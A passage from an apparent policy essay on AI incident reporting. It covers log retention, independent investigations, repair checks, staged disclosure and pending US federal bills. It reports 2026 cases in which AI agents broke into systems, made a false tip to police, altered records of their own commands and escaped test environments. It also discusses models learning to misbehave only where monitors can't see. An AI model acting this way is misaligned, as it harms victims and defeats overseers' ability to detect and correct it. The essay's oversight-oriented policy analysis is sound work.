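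The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long developers should keep records. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and longer to find some of its break-ins. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have had no record of these incidents to search. Keeping logs for a year would be safer, but it would be expensive and, for models in public use, would mean storing many people's conversations. A law could reduce both problems by requiring long storage only for agents in training, testing and internal use, where the state laws now produce the least information.

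The logs also need to be stored where the agents can't reach them. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case altered the record of their own commands. A separate system that records network traffic would let investigators compare an agent's log with what the agent did.

Investigators might also want the model itself, so that they can recreate the conditions of the incident and see whether it misbehaves again. But somebody could steal a dangerous model's weights for as long as the developer keeps them, so regulators would have to decide case by case how long that should be.

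Agreed technical standards don't exist yet. NIST discussed the subject with more than 400 participants in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. Lawmakers could authorize an agency to write the detailed rules once the standards are ready. Until then, they could forbid developers to destroy any records of a reported incident.

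### An investigator the company didn't choose

GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the state laws nor the European rules require them. OpenAI let outsiders in after the Hugging Face break-in, but it chose them and agreed how long they could stay.

CyberScoop's Johnson reports that critics also question why developers turn to small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established firms that specialise in responding to cyberattacks. The criticism has some force, but a security firm could easily have missed the most useful finding, why the agents decided to attack. Such an investigation needs people who understand networks and people who understand AI models, all appointed by someone other than the developer.

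Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates why a company's account needs checking. In November, METR concluded that the report had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR's findings appear in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and a separate review of the August report.

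A regulator who had read only Anthropic's August risk report would have underestimated the pace of research at one of the most forthcoming developers. Risk reports differ from incident reports, and the understatement may not have been deliberate, since research speed is hard to measure. Anthropic also gave METR the access that exposed the problem. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

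The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification requires powers that the state's reporting office lacks, such as the right to demand documents or interview staff. Arnold and Llerena would add investigative powers for cases where officials realise what they need to know only after a serious event.

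A body that investigates AI incidents should probably have a basis in statute. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate major cyberattacks. In 2024 the board published a critical account of a breach at Microsoft. But it could not issue subpoenas, and because no statute established it, the Department of Homeland Security was able to dissolve it by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese hacking of American telecoms companies.

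### Repairs that last

When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, the agents had a new message board within a day. OpenAI had fixed the specific gap but had not stopped the behaviour behind it.

The federal guidance recommends that developers verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work, and that executives be briefed on the risks and then decide whether to restart. GovAI would make repair plans and follow-up checks compulsory. After a serious incident, those checks could include having outsiders try to repeat the escape before the tests restart.

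Training a model to avoid behaviour that the developer's monitors caught can also hide a problem. The model may stop the behaviour, or it may learn to continue it only where the monitors can't see. Reports of escapes would fall in either case, so a regulator should check whether the monitors still work before treating fewer reports as proof of success. Staged escapes can be used for this check too.

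The Frontier Model Forum makes the fair point that requiring incident reports by law doesn't by itself enable officials to respond to incidents. It suggests building up staff and procedures alongside the duty to report. This is a reason to start with a narrow set of serious events and widen it as the agency grows. However, the law should set a date for the wider duty, which otherwise may never take effect.

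### Warning others without helping attackers

Developers can learn from an incident at another company only if somebody tells them about it. GovAI wants reporting systems to spread lessons across the industry, but confidentiality rules can prevent this. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government is better placed to handle national security threats. They note that the EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed an agreement to protect it.

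Publication has dangers too. A full account of a break-in may reveal a software flaw that other companies haven't fixed, or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a developer's monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it. A report may also contain commercial secrets, and the developer will be tempted to describe embarrassing facts as secrets.

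Most of these risks fade with time or depend on who reads the report, so a law could release the information in stages:

1. The victim and the maker of any flawed software get the technical details at once, so that they can protect themselves.
2. The regulator gets a short notice within 72 hours, and a fuller report once the developer has contained the incident.
3. Other frontier developers get a confidential warning that describes the agents' behaviour and the safeguard that failed.
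4. The public gets a summary after the repair, or after a fixed period such as 90 days if the repair takes longer.

People who otherwise disagree support several of these stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice followed by a thorough report, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline too short for proper analysis will produce unreliable accounts. Charnock and colleagues recommend public summaries, sometimes after a delay, with sensitive details going only to regulators or trusted third parties. OpenAI followed part of this sequence when it privately reported a vulnerability to the maker of its package server's software two weeks before its public announcement.

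The fixed period matters because a developer can always find a reason to wait. Some flaws will take longer than 90 days to repair, and the regulator could then delay publishing the dangerous details while still disclosing that an incident occurred. The regulator should make that decision because the developer has an interest in secrecy.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. None is law.

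| Proposal | Status | Deadline | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, released 4 June 2026 | 15 days | Protects whistleblowers and overrides state AI laws for three years |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House in June 2026 | 7 days | Covers attempts to evade control and dangerous capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | 72 hours | Covers loss of control without harm, and lets officials suspend a model |

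The Great American AI Act is a 269-page draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). They released it for comment and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports.

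Progress since then has been slow. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models, in response to the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

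The FRONTIER Act would greatly improve coverage. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a model's deception of its developer, even if no one was hurt. An agent's escape from its test environment seems to count as a loss of control, though the bill would be clearer if it defined the term. The Commerce Department's emergency power to suspend a model would also cover internal use.

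The bill does much less for the later steps. A report needs to contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Commerce would get no new money and no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident. The bill also omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Outside organisations assessing the very largest developers would have to alert Commerce to a catastrophic risk, but for other developers, officials could receive an alarming report and have no duty to act on it.

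The AI Incident Reporting Act sets a longer deadline but requires developers to report a broad range of events. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) lists attempts to get around controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down. The Commerce Department would check compliance, could impose fines of up to $2 million, and would have to tell Congress about the most dangerous cases within 48 hours. Developers would also have to report dangerous capabilities, which PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) presents as the bill's main purpose. Companies would usually discover these capabilities by testing a model, so this duty would give the government some of the information it could otherwise get from pre-release review.

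What happens to these proposals may depend on the disagreement over state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower set of state rules, covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Developers have good reason to want a single standard, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability.

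For incident reporting, the exchange has the advantage that the federal definition would cover events that the California, New York and Illinois laws miss. But those states would no longer be able to strengthen their own rules, as California is now considering doing. And if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, the bill as introduced would not restore the state ones.
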